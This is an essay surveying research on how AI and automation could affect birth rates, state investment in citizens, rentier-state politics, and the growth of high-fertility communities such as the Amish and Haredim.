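In *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, Adserà (2025) describes four channels through which AI could change who has children. The first is work and pay. There is good evidence about earlier technology here, but only argument about AI. Robots mainly threatened factory jobs, but according to an International Monetary Fund report that Adserà cites, women and educated workers are more exposed to AI. Many of them could also benefit from it, so even the direction of the effect on women's pay is uncertain.

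Adserà includes housework in this channel. In a survey she cites, 65 AI researchers in Japan and the United Kingdom estimated that within ten years machines could save people 39% of the time they spend on domestic tasks. They estimated 44% for housework, such as laundry, but only 28% for care, such as looking after a baby. Whether parents would have more children if they saved this time is still disputed.

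Adserà's second channel is reproductive medicine and fertility-tracking apps. There is evidence that educated people use fertility treatment more, but she does not estimate how many births AI adds.

The third channel is dating apps, for which there is evidence about couples but not about births. A 2017 survey found that online had been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013. Research in Germany found that highly educated women had higher marriage rates when they met partners online. Couples who met online also shared routine housework more equally. These are associations, and people who date online may differ from others in ways that also affect marriage. Adserà argues that algorithms could increasingly pair people with similar education, leaving those with insecure jobs less able to find a partner and afford children.

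The fourth channel is what people see online about the costs of parenthood and the right age for it. Adserà's case for this channel is mostly argument, and Adserà asks for more research. The Brazilian television programmes described earlier changed family size, but they showed every viewer the same small families. A personalised feed could show large families to people who already want one and expensive nurseries to people who are unsure.

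Adserà's essay does not discuss AI companions, the chatbots that some people use as friends or romantic partners, and the robot studies do not measure their effect on births. A companion could lower births by taking the place of a partner, or raise them by helping a lonely person gain the confidence to look for one. If companions led one woman in twenty to have no children when she would otherwise have had an average-sized family, births would fall by 5%, more than the Italian estimate for robots. The effect would be hard to measure because an app can reach a whole country in a day. Television reached some parts of Brazil years before others, so researchers could compare births between them.

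### A model of AI, ageing and family size

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, puts AI, ageing and births into one model, in which wages, interest rates and family size adjust to one another. People work when young and, if they survive, retire when old. Workers choose how much to spend and save and how many children to have. Each child takes about 19.5% of the household's time. Firms produce output Y with ordinary capital K, labour H and AI capital A:

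Y = K^0.33 × (H^ρ + (φA)^ρ)^(0.67/ρ)

Here φ is the productivity of AI, and ρ describes how easily AI can replace workers. Yango sets ρ at 0.5. At this value, AI takes over some tasks but raises output enough for the wage to rise. If ρ is above 0.67, more AI lowers the wage.

Solving the household's problem gives the number of children:

n = (1 + d/w) / (κ(2 + βγ))

Here w is the wage, d is dividend income, κ is the time each child takes, β is the weight people put on the future, and γ is their chance of surviving into retirement. As in the earlier worked example, births rise only when unearned income, in this case dividends, grows faster than wages.

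In Yango's simulation, a small, temporary improvement in AI raises output by 0.11% and the wage by 0.027%. If dividends grow in line with output, the formula implies that births rise by about 0.01%. When people expect to live longer, they save more for retirement and have about 0.2% fewer children. Their savings pay for more capital, including AI, while fewer births shrink the next generation's workforce. When the disturbances to AI and longevity are equally large, longevity accounts for 99.9% of the variation in births.

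The result depends heavily on ρ, which measures how easily AI replaces labour. Yango considers very high values implausible because estimates for ordinary capital are much lower, but acknowledges that there are few direct estimates for AI. Transformative AI would replace labour far more easily than ordinary machines do.

Yango reports that if AI can replace workers easily enough, improvements in AI lower both wages and births. The fall in births is surprising because, under the household formula, dividends would have to shrink even faster than wages. The formula also assumes that raising a child takes time but no money, and that every working household receives the same dividends. It implies that a family with no dividends would have about 1.8 children however low its wage fell, which cannot be right once parents are unable to buy food. The model is therefore more useful for small changes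 in AI than for a collapse in wages.

### Scarce young workers as a cause of automation

Low birth rates can also cause automation. When few young people enter the workforce, labour becomes scarce and firms have more reason to buy machines. Yango cites 2022 research by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which the countries with the most old people relative to workers also had the most robots per worker. A simple comparison of countries could therefore link robots with low births even if robots had no effect on families. The regional studies reduce this problem by following the same places over time. The delay between birth and work also reduces it, since a child born in 2010 was not yet in the workforce in 2016.

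Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott studied the effects of low birth rates in a 2026 working paper, *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summarized the main results in *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). Across countries, one fewer birth per hundred people in 1950 was associated with about 26% more output per working-age adult in 2020. Across 722 American commuting zones, one fewer birth per hundred people in 1940 was associated with about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. For comparison, the world's birth rate fell from 3.78 per hundred people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025.

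Places with lower birth rates also produced a larger share of patents for labour-saving technology, which supports the idea that scarce labour encourages automation. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) describes another test based on deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths were concentrated among young men, while civilian deaths left the age structure largely unchanged. More military deaths were associated with higher later output per person, and more civilian deaths with lower output. This suggests that a shortage of young workers matters more than a small population. The researchers found no evidence that the gains came from families or schools investing more in each child, so the quantity-quality trade-off does not seem to explain them.

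These are associations, and countries with low birth rates in 1950 differed from others in many ways, though the results held after the researchers controlled for education, urbanisation and regional trends. They found no significant link between birth rates and total output, but this does not show that no link exists. Future declines may also be much larger than past ones. China's working-age population, for example, could fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, according to MIT's brief.

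In *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, Weil (2026) expects continued low fertility to reduce American living standards a little, after a long delay. He also finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower living standards for several decades.

If total output holds up, a society with few births can lose members without losing resources. Competition for wealth or military power would then put little pressure on it to change its norms about family size, even as its share of the world's population shrank. Automation could make this more common by weakening the link between a society's population and its output.

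### From some workers to nearly all

The American estimates can't simply be extrapolated to much larger increases in robots. An extra 1.9 robots per thousand workers reduced births within marriage by 12%, so if the effect were linear, an extra 16 or so per thousand would reduce them to zero. The relationship must stop being linear at some point, but these data can't show where.

Regional comparisons also miss anything that affects a whole country at once, as would happen if robots made goods cheaper everywhere or made young people in every state worry about their future. Transformative AI would probably reach every region, and parents everywhere might change what they expect for their children.

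Workers displaced by robots could also look for other jobs. Anelli and colleagues cite an estimate that robots caused almost 23% of the fall in German manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014, but new service jobs offset the loss. If AI could do those service jobs too, displaced workers would have far fewer alternatives.

Becker's and Wilson's explanations lead to different predictions if most wages disappear. If couples marry partly because one partner earns more, that reason for marriage would largely vanish, even if the state gave everyone a comfortable income. If the man's own income matters instead, state payments could replace lost wages and marriage might recover. The Swedish lottery study seems to support the second view, since men who won more were more likely to marry. But a lottery prize, unlike a payment to everyone, makes a man richer than his neighbours.

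## Oil-rich states: investment in people whose labour is not needed

A state that replaced lost wages with payments to everyone would need money that did not come from taxing workers. Some governments already have it. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from a natural resource, usually oil, instead of taxes on its people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would put many more governments in this position. They expect governments to rely more on company taxes as AI firms replace wage earners as the main taxpayers. Company taxes provided an average of 11.5% of state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

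### Why governments pay for schools

A government that taxes wages can make money by educating people. Suppose schooling a child costs it $50,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $200,000. With a tax rate of 30%, the government collects an extra $60,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead. If AI halved the gain in earnings, the government would collect $30,000 and lose $20,000. (These figures are illustrative and ignore the long wait for the taxes.)

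Taxes also give people some power over their government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and that even routine tax collection depends on most people complying without force. A government that relies on its citizens in these ways has to offer them something in return, such as schools, courts or a vote. Oil money makes a government less dependent on its citizens. It can leave them untaxed, which gives them less reason to take part in politics, and use the oil money to keep the army and the leading families loyal.

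Schooling is still profitable for a government with oil, which in the example would gain $10,000 by educating the child. It may choose not to because it already has plenty of money, or because its rulers fear that educated people will demand a say in government. Oil exports can also raise the value of the currency, which makes the country's other exports more expensive and leaves fewer skilled jobs. AI could remove the profit itself, so oil states show how governments behave when they can do without workers' taxes, but not how they would behave if workers earned too little to be worth taxing.

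### The argument about AI

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. American workers have received around 60% of national output for more than a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them get it by working. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI.

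In the milder outcome they describe, people stay well off through shares or state payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the severe one, AI firms bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. State payments might prevent this, but people would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. (The paper makes a parallel argument about culture, which might no longer need human carriers.)

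David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, goes further in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects investors to stop funding universities and other training because machines would offer better returns. He also thinks that states that let citizens take a meaningful part in government would be at a disadvantage. People living on a state income could get richer mainly by lobbying for larger payments to their own group, so politics would become a constant, unstable fight over money.

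Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that states have existed for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for about two hundred. He explains its rise using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's work on what elites fear. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, because a government can easily divide up land and hand it out. Factory owners had less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from public schools, which gave them better workers. Refusing to share power was riskier for them too, because workers lived close together in cities, could strike and served in mass armies.

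Full automation would undo most of these changes. Strikes would achieve nothing, elites would gain nothing from educating the public, and a large class living on state payments would have strong reason to vote for redistribution. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) gives a more recent version of this argument, describing modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

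Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, mainly because it has been rare. He finds the economic theories harder to judge. Rarity alone is weak evidence, since mass literacy and low child mortality are just as recent and few people expect them to vanish for that reason. The argument needs evidence that governments neglect people whose work they can do without.

### Schooling in resource-rich countries

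Gylfason (2000), in *Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development*, found less schooling in countries where natural capital, such as oil and minerals, made up a larger share of national wealth. The table restates his estimates for a 10-percentage-point difference in that share.

| Measure, 1980–97 | Countries | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on education | 90 | −0.6% of national income |
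| Years of schooling a girl could expect | 52 | −2.2 years |
| Secondary-school enrolment | 91 | −18 percentage points |

Members of OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters, sent 57% of their young people to secondary school in 1997, compared with 64% worldwide.

These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of resources. National wealth, as Gylfason measures it, includes human capital, so a country can lower its natural share by educating people. If two countries each have oil worth 20 units and machines worth 30, but human capital is worth 50 units in one and 150 in the other, the natural share is 20% in the first and 10% in the second. Gylfason acknowledges this bias but doubts that it is serious, because other measures of dependence on resources show a similar link with economic growth. Poverty is another problem, since poor countries tend to have both less schooling and a larger natural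 share. Once Gylfason allows for income in 1965, the estimated difference in enrolment falls by about half, to 9 points.

In *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation*, Stijns (2001) reached the opposite conclusion with data on 102 countries from 1970 to 1999. Countries with more mineral wealth had more human capital, and an extra dollar of income from resources raised spending on education by five cents a year. The world spent almost 5% of its income on education in 1997, so if the extra dollar arrives every year, governments seem to have spent about the same share of resource income on education as the world spent of its income overall. Stijns (2009) later estimated that moving from the top quarter of countries to the bottom quarter, ranked by underground wealth per person, lowers women's average schooling by about 1.5 years.

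Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Stijns measures abundance, or how many resources a country has, while Gylfason measures dependence, or how large those resources are compared with the country's other wealth. Norway has a lot of oil per person but also many other sources of wealth, so it ranks higher on abundance than on dependence. *The effects of natural resources on human capital accumulation* (Mousavi and Clark, 2021) surveys studies of both kinds. Most find that resources harm education and health, though a minority find mixed or beneficial effects.

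Spending figures can mislead in a similar way. Cockx and Francken (2016), in *Natural resources*, followed 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that dependence on resources lowered public spending on education relative to national output. Their earlier paper, *Natural resource wealth and public social spending* (2015), found the same pattern in the Middle East and North Africa, with a particularly strong effect for oil. But if oil doubles a country's output and the government raises its education budget by half, education spending falls by a quarter as a share of output even though schools have more money.

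The quality of government may explain why the averages differ. Cabrales and Hauk, in *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, find that natural resources are associated with more human capital in countries with good political institutions and less in countries with bad ones. Sub-Saharan Africa fits the second pattern. According to ECDPM's *From mines and wells to well-built minds*, resource-rich countries there spend less on education and health than their neighbours and get poorer results from extra spending. Oil revenue alone therefore doesn't reliably make governments stop educating people. It seems to give them more freedom to choose, and their choice depends on who has power over them.

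### Norway and the Gulf

Norway and Saudi Arabia both export oil, but they had very different governments before they grew rich. The schooling and birth figures below are rounded United Nations estimates.

| | Norway | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of state revenue from oil | about 30% | 75% |
| Average schooling of adults, 2022 | 13 years | 11 years |
| National government | elected parliament | monarchy, no national elections |
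| Births per woman, around 1980 | 1.7 | about 7 |
| Births per woman, 2023 | 1.4 | about 2.3 |

Norwegian law treats oil as common property. Gylfason reports that the government took about 80% of the income from it and invested the proceeds abroad. The resulting fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The share of young people going to college or university still rose, from 26% in 1980 to 62% in 1997. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubts that other countries could easily copy this. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and when it found oil it already had little corruption, working courts and a critical press.

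The two countries differ much more in political rights than in schooling. Saudi Arabia has educated most of its people without letting them choose their government. A state might therefore keep funding education long after it has stopped listening to educated people, although the argument about AI often treats schools and votes as parts of the same bargain.

Other autocracies with oil have done far less for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists cited by Drago and Laine, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power during an armed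 rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. Equatorial Guinea's president has kept the oil money within a small circle.

The Gulf also helps test whether state money raises births. In the worked example about the Industrial Revolution, income that did not come from work led couples to have more children. Saudi citizens receive free schooling and health care and help with housing, but births per woman have fallen by about two-thirds since 1980. This figure covers all residents, including foreign workers who receive few of these benefits, so the fall among citizens may be somewhat smaller.

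Better child survival explains only part of such a fall. At Oman's death rate in 1971, a woman with seven children would have lost about one of them. The form of the payments may matter more. Gulf states pass much of their oil money to citizens as salaries for government jobs, and in the worked example a higher salary does not raise births, while other income does. Jobs that require a diploma also give parents a reason to keep each child in school longer. Girls' education and later marriage probably also reduced births. Replacing lost wages with cash for everyone would be a different policy, but the Gulf gives little support to the idea that families stay large when the state is generous.

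### Reasons governments might still invest in people

Many economists doubt that AI would make people unemployable, because of comparative advantage. Even if AI did every job better, people could specialise in the jobs where its lead was smallest, leaving AI free for work where its lead was larger. Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies that hiring people has costs beyond their wages. He says firms would not want to employ 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that adults may come to look just as unreliable.

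A simple formula shows when each side is right. Suppose an hour of AI time costs c and does as much work as k hours of a person's time, and managing the person costs s an hour. The highest wage an employer would pay is

c/k − s

If an hour of AI time costs $2 and replaces 20 hours of human work, an hour of human work is worth 10 cents, and the job disappears if managing the worker costs more than that. If AI time is scarce and costs $400 an hour, the same hour of human work is worth $20 before management costs. The objection that people would still have paid work depends on the price of AI time as much as on how capable AI is. It is most convincing while chips and electricity are scarce, and it weakens if AI becomes cheap faster than it becomes more productive. Even if jobs survived at a wage of a few cents, a government would collect hardly any tax from them.

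Governments also fund schools for reasons that have little to do with tax. Rulers may want loyal subjects or a reputation for being modern, and elected politicians want parents' votes. These motives help explain why Saudi Arabia built so many schools even though it could live on oil revenue. Drago and Laine accept that autocrats sometimes buy loyalty this way but don't expect it to last, because a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them once the threat has passed.

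Another reason for optimism is that good institutions often survive a windfall. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The richest democracies would face AI with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its companies, hospitals and army still need Norwegians. Norway's democracy has survived a large income from oil, but that doesn't tell us whether democracy would survive if the state needed nobody's work.

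### Automated soldiers and police

All oil states still need soldiers and police to protect the government. Kulveit and colleagues describe two limits this places on a government. Soldiers and police may turn against a government that treats their families too badly, or stand aside while others revolt. Individual officers can also refuse an order, such as an order to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would weaken both limits and help a government find and stop a protest before it grew.

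Rulers of such a state would have much less reason to buy loyalty, because disloyal people could do little harm. They might still want prestige, but they can get that from one famous university and a space programme, without a good school in every village. Comparative advantage could keep some people in work regardless of who the soldiers are, but it would not protect their rights.

Votes and courts are harder to judge. An elected government that loses its majority leaves office partly because the army would not help it stay. If machines did the army's work, the outcome would depend on whose orders they followed. Machines that obeyed only lawful orders might protect an election better than human officers, who sometimes join coups. But if the machines obeyed whoever held office, one leader could end a long democratic tradition. A country with strong institutions has the best chance of deciding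 well whose orders the machines should follow, but it would have to decide before its leaders no longer needed soldiers' cooperation.

### Neglect within states and competition between them

Two separate effects could reduce how much states do for people. A government might spend less on its citizens because it no longer gains from them, even if it had no rivals. Or governments might want to look after their citizens but be outcompeted by states that don't. Equatorial Guinea's neglect of its citizens is an example of the first effect and provides almost no evidence about the second.

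So far, competition between states seems to have favoured educating people. Income per person fell by 1.3% a year in the OPEC countries between 1965 and 1998, while it grew by 2.2% a year in low- and middle-income countries. Gylfason estimates that a 10-percentage-point higher share of natural capital goes with about one percentage point less growth a year, and he attributes almost half of this to lower school enrolment. The comparison makes OPEC look worse because oil was unusually cheap in 1998, and the growth estimates have the same problems as the schooling estimates. Still, none of this evidence suggests that neglecting people helped states grow. Duvenaud's claim about competition depends on AI reversing this pattern.

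If machines no longer needed workers, a state could outgrow its rivals by spending less on its people and more on machines. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produced 30 cents of output a year, however many machines there were. A state that moved 10% of its output from its people's living standards to new machines would then grow 3 percentage points a year faster than a rival that did not, and its economy would double relative to the rival's in about 23 years. Today the same policy would achieve much less, because extra machines need people to run them and worse schools make those people less productive.

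Faster growth does not necessarily let one state replace another, since a smaller country can survive if it keeps its territory and allies. The cost of looking after people could also fall as a share of output. If output grew tenfold, a standard of living that had cost 10% of output would cost 1%. A state that stopped providing it would then grow only 0.3 percentage points a year faster, and would take about 230 years to double in size relative to a state that continued. This assumes that the population and its demands stay the same while the economy grows. Duvenaud expects citizens to keep pressing for more, and land and energy might become more expensive as machines competed for them.

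## The Amish and the Haredim: growth through large families

A culture can grow faster than its neighbours without a bigger economy or army if its members have more children and most of those children stay. The Amish and the Haredim are doing this today. The Amish are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. The Haredim, whom outsiders often call ultra-Orthodox Jews, organise their lives around religious law and study, and more of them live in Israel than anywhere else.

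The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. Estimates of Israel's Haredi population differ by about a tenth. Cahaner and Malach (2025) give 1.45 million in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*. Regev and Miletzky (2026) give 1.31 million in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, using an algorithm that identifies Haredim in government records by where they live and went to school. Both teams work for institutes with a stake in the subject. Cahaner and Malach's institute promotes Haredi integration, and the foreword to Regev and Miletzky's report objects to people using such data to portray the Haredim as a threat.

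| | Amish | Haredim in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 | 1.31–1.45 million |
| Children | five or more per family | 6.2–6.5 per woman |
| Retention rate | 85% or more | about 86.5% |
| Recent growth per year | 3.2% | 3.45–4.2% |
| Years to double at that rate | 22 | 17–20 |

The retention rate is the share of children raised in a community who stay in it as adults, which for the Amish means joining the church as young adults. Converts add little to either group. Regev and Miletzky estimate that 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews become Haredi, while 13.5% of young Haredim leave. If no one joined or left, the Haredi population would grow by 3.85% a year instead of 3.45%.

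### School, work and technology

Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that the Amish are also exempt from military conscription and from paying into or collecting Social Security, the American state pension. Farming was once their main source of income, but many now build houses, make furniture or run small businesses.

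Each Amish congregation, rather than a central authority, decides which technologies its members may use. Members discuss and reaffirm the congregation's rules, called the Ordnung, before communion, usually twice a year. They consider how a device would affect family and church life. Many congregations forbid members to own a car but let them hire a driver, or ban telephones in the house but allow one in a shared booth. There are now 3,285 congregations, typically with 20 to 40 households each. Families who disagree with their church can help found a new settlement elsewhere, so rules vary from place to place.

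Haredi communities give rabbis much more say over technology. Many Haredim carry "kosher" phones, which block the internet and have a rabbinical committee's approval, and others use filtered connections. Even so, Cahaner and Malach report that 69% of Haredi adults used the internet in 2024, compared with 28% in 2008–09.

Haredi boys and girls receive very different schooling. Only 16% of boys take any of Israel's school-leaving exams, compared with 77% of girls. Many men then study religious texts full time, some long after they marry. Women are often the main earners, and 81% have a job, compared with 54% of men. State support, charity and interest-free community loans help families manage, but a third of families are poor.

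The Amish and the Haredim both have large families but support them differently. The Amish mostly live by their own work and accept little from the state, while the Haredim depend more on public money and on jobs outside the community. In both communities, schools, marriages and friendships keep most children among people who also expect to have large families.

### From 3 million people to 8 billion

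The growth of such a community in one generation is roughly

children per couple × retention rate ÷ 2

because it takes two parents to produce the children. Six children and a retention rate of 85% give 2.55, so each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last. The formula ignores converts, early deaths and people who never marry.

Suppose the Amish and all the world's Haredim together number about 3 million. If they doubled every 20 years, they would number 96 million in a century and 8 billion in about 230 years. The next table shows how much this growth depends on family size and retention, assuming 28 years between generations.

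| Children per couple | Retention rate | Growth per generation | Years to double | Years from 3 million to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | ×2.55 | 21 | 240 |
| 5 | 85% | ×2.13 | 26 | 290 |
| 6 | 60% | ×1.80 | 33 | 380 |
| 4 | 85% | ×1.70 | 37 | 420 |
| 3 | 85% | ×1.28 | 80 | 910 |
| 3 | 60% | ×0.90 | shrinks | never |

Both communities seem to be growing more slowly than they used to. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* gives figures of about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, which implies growth of 4.4% a year. Amish growth averaged 3.2% a year between 2017 and 2026. In the latest year, the population grew by 10,245, or 2.5%, and at that rate it would take 28 years to double. A single year's estimate could easily be off, but the fall from 4.4% to 3.2% also suggests a slowdown.

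Haredi women averaged 7.5 children in 2003–05 and 6.5 in 2021–23, according to Cahaner and Malach. Regev and Miletzky attribute the decline to the cost of living, women's growing awareness of their own well-being, and women entering more demanding professions. Young women used to marry while still training. Better jobs now require longer training, and more women finish it before they marry. This looks like the quantity-quality trade-off from the Industrial Revolution, in a community that rejects much of modern life.

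If Haredi fertility kept falling by one child every 18 years, it would reach 2.3 at the end of this century. With 86.5% of children staying, growth stops at roughly that level. A population of 3 million following this path would grow about fivefold, or somewhat more because so many of its members are young, and would remain far below 8 billion. A straight line is a crude forecast, and Cahaner and Malach see little change in fertility over the past decade. Still, Haredi family size has not held steady for even one generation, and the 230-year projection requires it to do so for about eight.

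Even modest changes in birth rates matter within forty years. Regev and Miletzky project that Israel will have 5.1 million Haredim in 2065, or 23% of the population, if Haredi women continue to have an average of 6.2 children. If the average is five, the projection falls to 3.8 million, or 18%. An earlier official projection that planners relied on put the share at 32%.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

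Hanson expects groups like these to eventually replace most of today's population. This forecast is the last step of his argument about cultural drift.

1. Competition between whole cultures used to keep their norms adaptive, because cultures with harmful norms tended to shrink or disappear.
2. Over the past few centuries many cultures have merged, so there is less variety for selection to act on.
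3. Famine and war have become rarer, so a culture with harmful norms can last much longer.
4. Norms within the remaining cultures now change faster than before.
5. Many of the changes are maladaptive, and falling birth rates are the clearest sign.
6. Populations shrink, innovation stalls, and insular groups with many children slowly take over.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk by Hanson, compares the first step to biology, where he thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* gives his timetable for the last step. Innovation would stop in around 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of groups like the Amish and Haredim would need hundreds of years to repopulate the earth.

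The first step holds only if group selection was strong, which Smith and others doubt. The claim about variety is more plausible, but it depends on what counts as a culture. National cultures may be growing more alike while the number of Amish congregations, each with its own rules, rises by more than a hundred a year.

Hanson attributes low birth rates to old norms that work badly in new conditions. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists possible examples: pensions replace children as security in old age, contraception separates sex from having children, and the pursuit of status leads people into cities and long years of education. Economists would describe several of these as ordinary responses to incentives. The difference matters for predicting AI's effects, because a response to incentives should reverse when the incentives do, while a norm that has drifted might not. Fernández-Villaverde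 and Norrick find that the usual explanations fit the recent decline poorly. This gives Hanson some support, but it does not show that weaker selection is the cause.

The claim that innovation will stall is harder to accept. Acemoglu and his co-authors found that places with lower birth rates produced a larger share of patents for labour-saving technology, and AI might do much of the research that a smaller population could not. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson replies that human-level AI would not stop cultural drift by itself, and he has the same worry about digital minds. He thinks replacement by the Amish or Haredim might reset culture to a healthier state, but he expects drift to resume unless these groups limit change better than modern societies have, or keep more variety or stronger selection. The Amish system of small, separate congregations might prevent drift at the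 group's current size, but it is much less clear that the system would survive if the Amish had to run cities, hospitals and an army.

### Models of inherited family size

Hanson's forecast assumes that children from large families reliably have large families themselves. Collins and Page (2018) make a related assumption about genes in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They use a heritability of 0.3, meaning that genetic differences account for 30% of the variation in how many children people have. Twin studies in rich countries give roughly this figure.

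In their model, average fertility f changes over a generation by

h² × (θ − f)

where h² is heritability and θ is the average size of family that children grow up in. θ is always larger than f when families differ in size, because large families contain more of the children. If half of all families have one child and half have three, the average family has two children, but three-quarters of the children come from a family of three, so θ is 2.5.

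Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. Under that formula θ is always f + 1, so the gap is one child and fertility rises by 0.3 children every generation, or about one child per century. Because of this rise, they project world fertility of 2.21 children per woman for 2095–2100, compared with 1.82 in the United Nations method they modify, and a population in 2100 of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

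The equation includes nothing that would stop the rise, or that would let people in countries with already low fertility start wanting fewer children. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural change could speed up or slow down the increase, but so far it seems to have done more than change its pace. They project that world fertility will fall slowly to 2.21 by the end of the century, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that it is probably below replacement already.

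Hanson adds that selection for large families did not save ancient Rome from decline. The comparison is doubtful because historians disagree about whether Romans as a whole chose small families. One of the heritability paper's authors called the idea interesting in a reply under Hanson's essay, but said that anyone who expects a long decline has to explain how culture could keep outweighing an effect that builds up every generation.

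*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) presents models in which low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. According to Colleran, 80% of the population starts with a hidden preference for small families. Births fall once these people have someone to copy, then recover as the descendants of the other 20% multiply, unless a new way of life appeals to those descendants too. For the Amish and Haredim, the question is whether the modern world will keep producing temptations that their current rules do not cover.

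*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg and colleagues, 2022) shows that a population can shrink even if no new ways of life appear. The paper counts daughters, so replacement is one daughter per woman. In its example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four-fifths of the high-fertility women's daughters stay high-fertility, and a quarter of the low-fertility women's daughters become high-fertility.

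Women of the high-fertility type have an average of 1.2 daughters, but only 80% of those daughters remain in the type. That leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 per woman, which is below replacement. Recruits from the other type make up only some of the loss, because that type has few daughters. In the long run the whole population shrinks by about 1.3% each generation. If retention were 85%, it would grow by about 4% each generation.

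The Amish are far from this danger at present. Couples have six children, half of them daughters, and 85% stay, so each woman has 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 daughters who remain Amish. Arenberg and colleagues' other objection, that even high-fertility groups are having fewer children, is therefore more relevant. They divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and fertility was falling in all of them. Among religious and non-religious American women, completed fertility fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

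Outside separate communities, family size passes only weakly from parents to children. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports early correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between the family sizes of British upper-class mothers and daughters, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that the link in France fell by half between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s, though studies elsewhere have mostly found it stable or rising. The contrast with the Amish suggests that their churches and schools account for much of their success in passing on large families.

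### When small families spread by imitation

Denton and colleagues' model of contraception helps explain why separation matters so much. As the opening section described, a norm of having fewer children can spread if people adopt it from their peers often enough to make up for the lost births. Denton and colleagues also include the effect of education, which they call niche construction because one cultural trait changes the conditions in which another spreads. While the norm is rare and everyone values education, it spreads if

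h(1 − ψ)(1 + γ) > f / (2 − f)

Here h is the chance of adopting the norm after meeting someone who holds it, ψ is the pressure to conform, and γ is how much education helps the norm spread. f is now the proportional fall in births when both partners accept the norm. The formula assumes that when parents disagree, their children are equally likely to take after either one.

Suppose that accepting the norm reduces a family from six children to two, so f is two-thirds and the right-hand side is 0.5. With no pressure to conform and no effect of education, the norm spreads if more than half of such meetings lead to adoption. If education doubles the norm's appeal (γ = 1), the threshold falls to a quarter. If education has no effect but the pressure to conform is fairly strong (ψ = 0.5), the norm cannot spread, because h would have to exceed 1.

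An Amish upbringing, with its short schooling in community schools and strong pressure to conform, is close to the last case. The model's result depends on assuming that people can learn from peers to accept small families, but that those who already accept them cannot learn from peers to want large ones. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a confident, admired religious community might win converts this way. It also treats everyone as part of one social network, while the Amish and Haredim have worked for generations to keep theirs separate.

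### Growth depends on tolerant neighbours

Large families cannot protect a community if its neighbours decide to destroy it. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian movement in southern France whose members believed that the material world was evil. Pope Innocent III proclaimed a crusade against them in 1208. The fighting began the next year and lasted twenty years, about as long as the Amish population now takes to double. Inquisitors hunted down most of the remaining Cathars over the following century.

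The Cathars are a poor test of growth through large families, because their clergy were celibate and the movement spread mainly through conversion. We can't know how long it would have lasted in peace. Their example does show that force can end a culture faster than differences in birth rates can build one, and that a movement's spread may provoke an attack on it.

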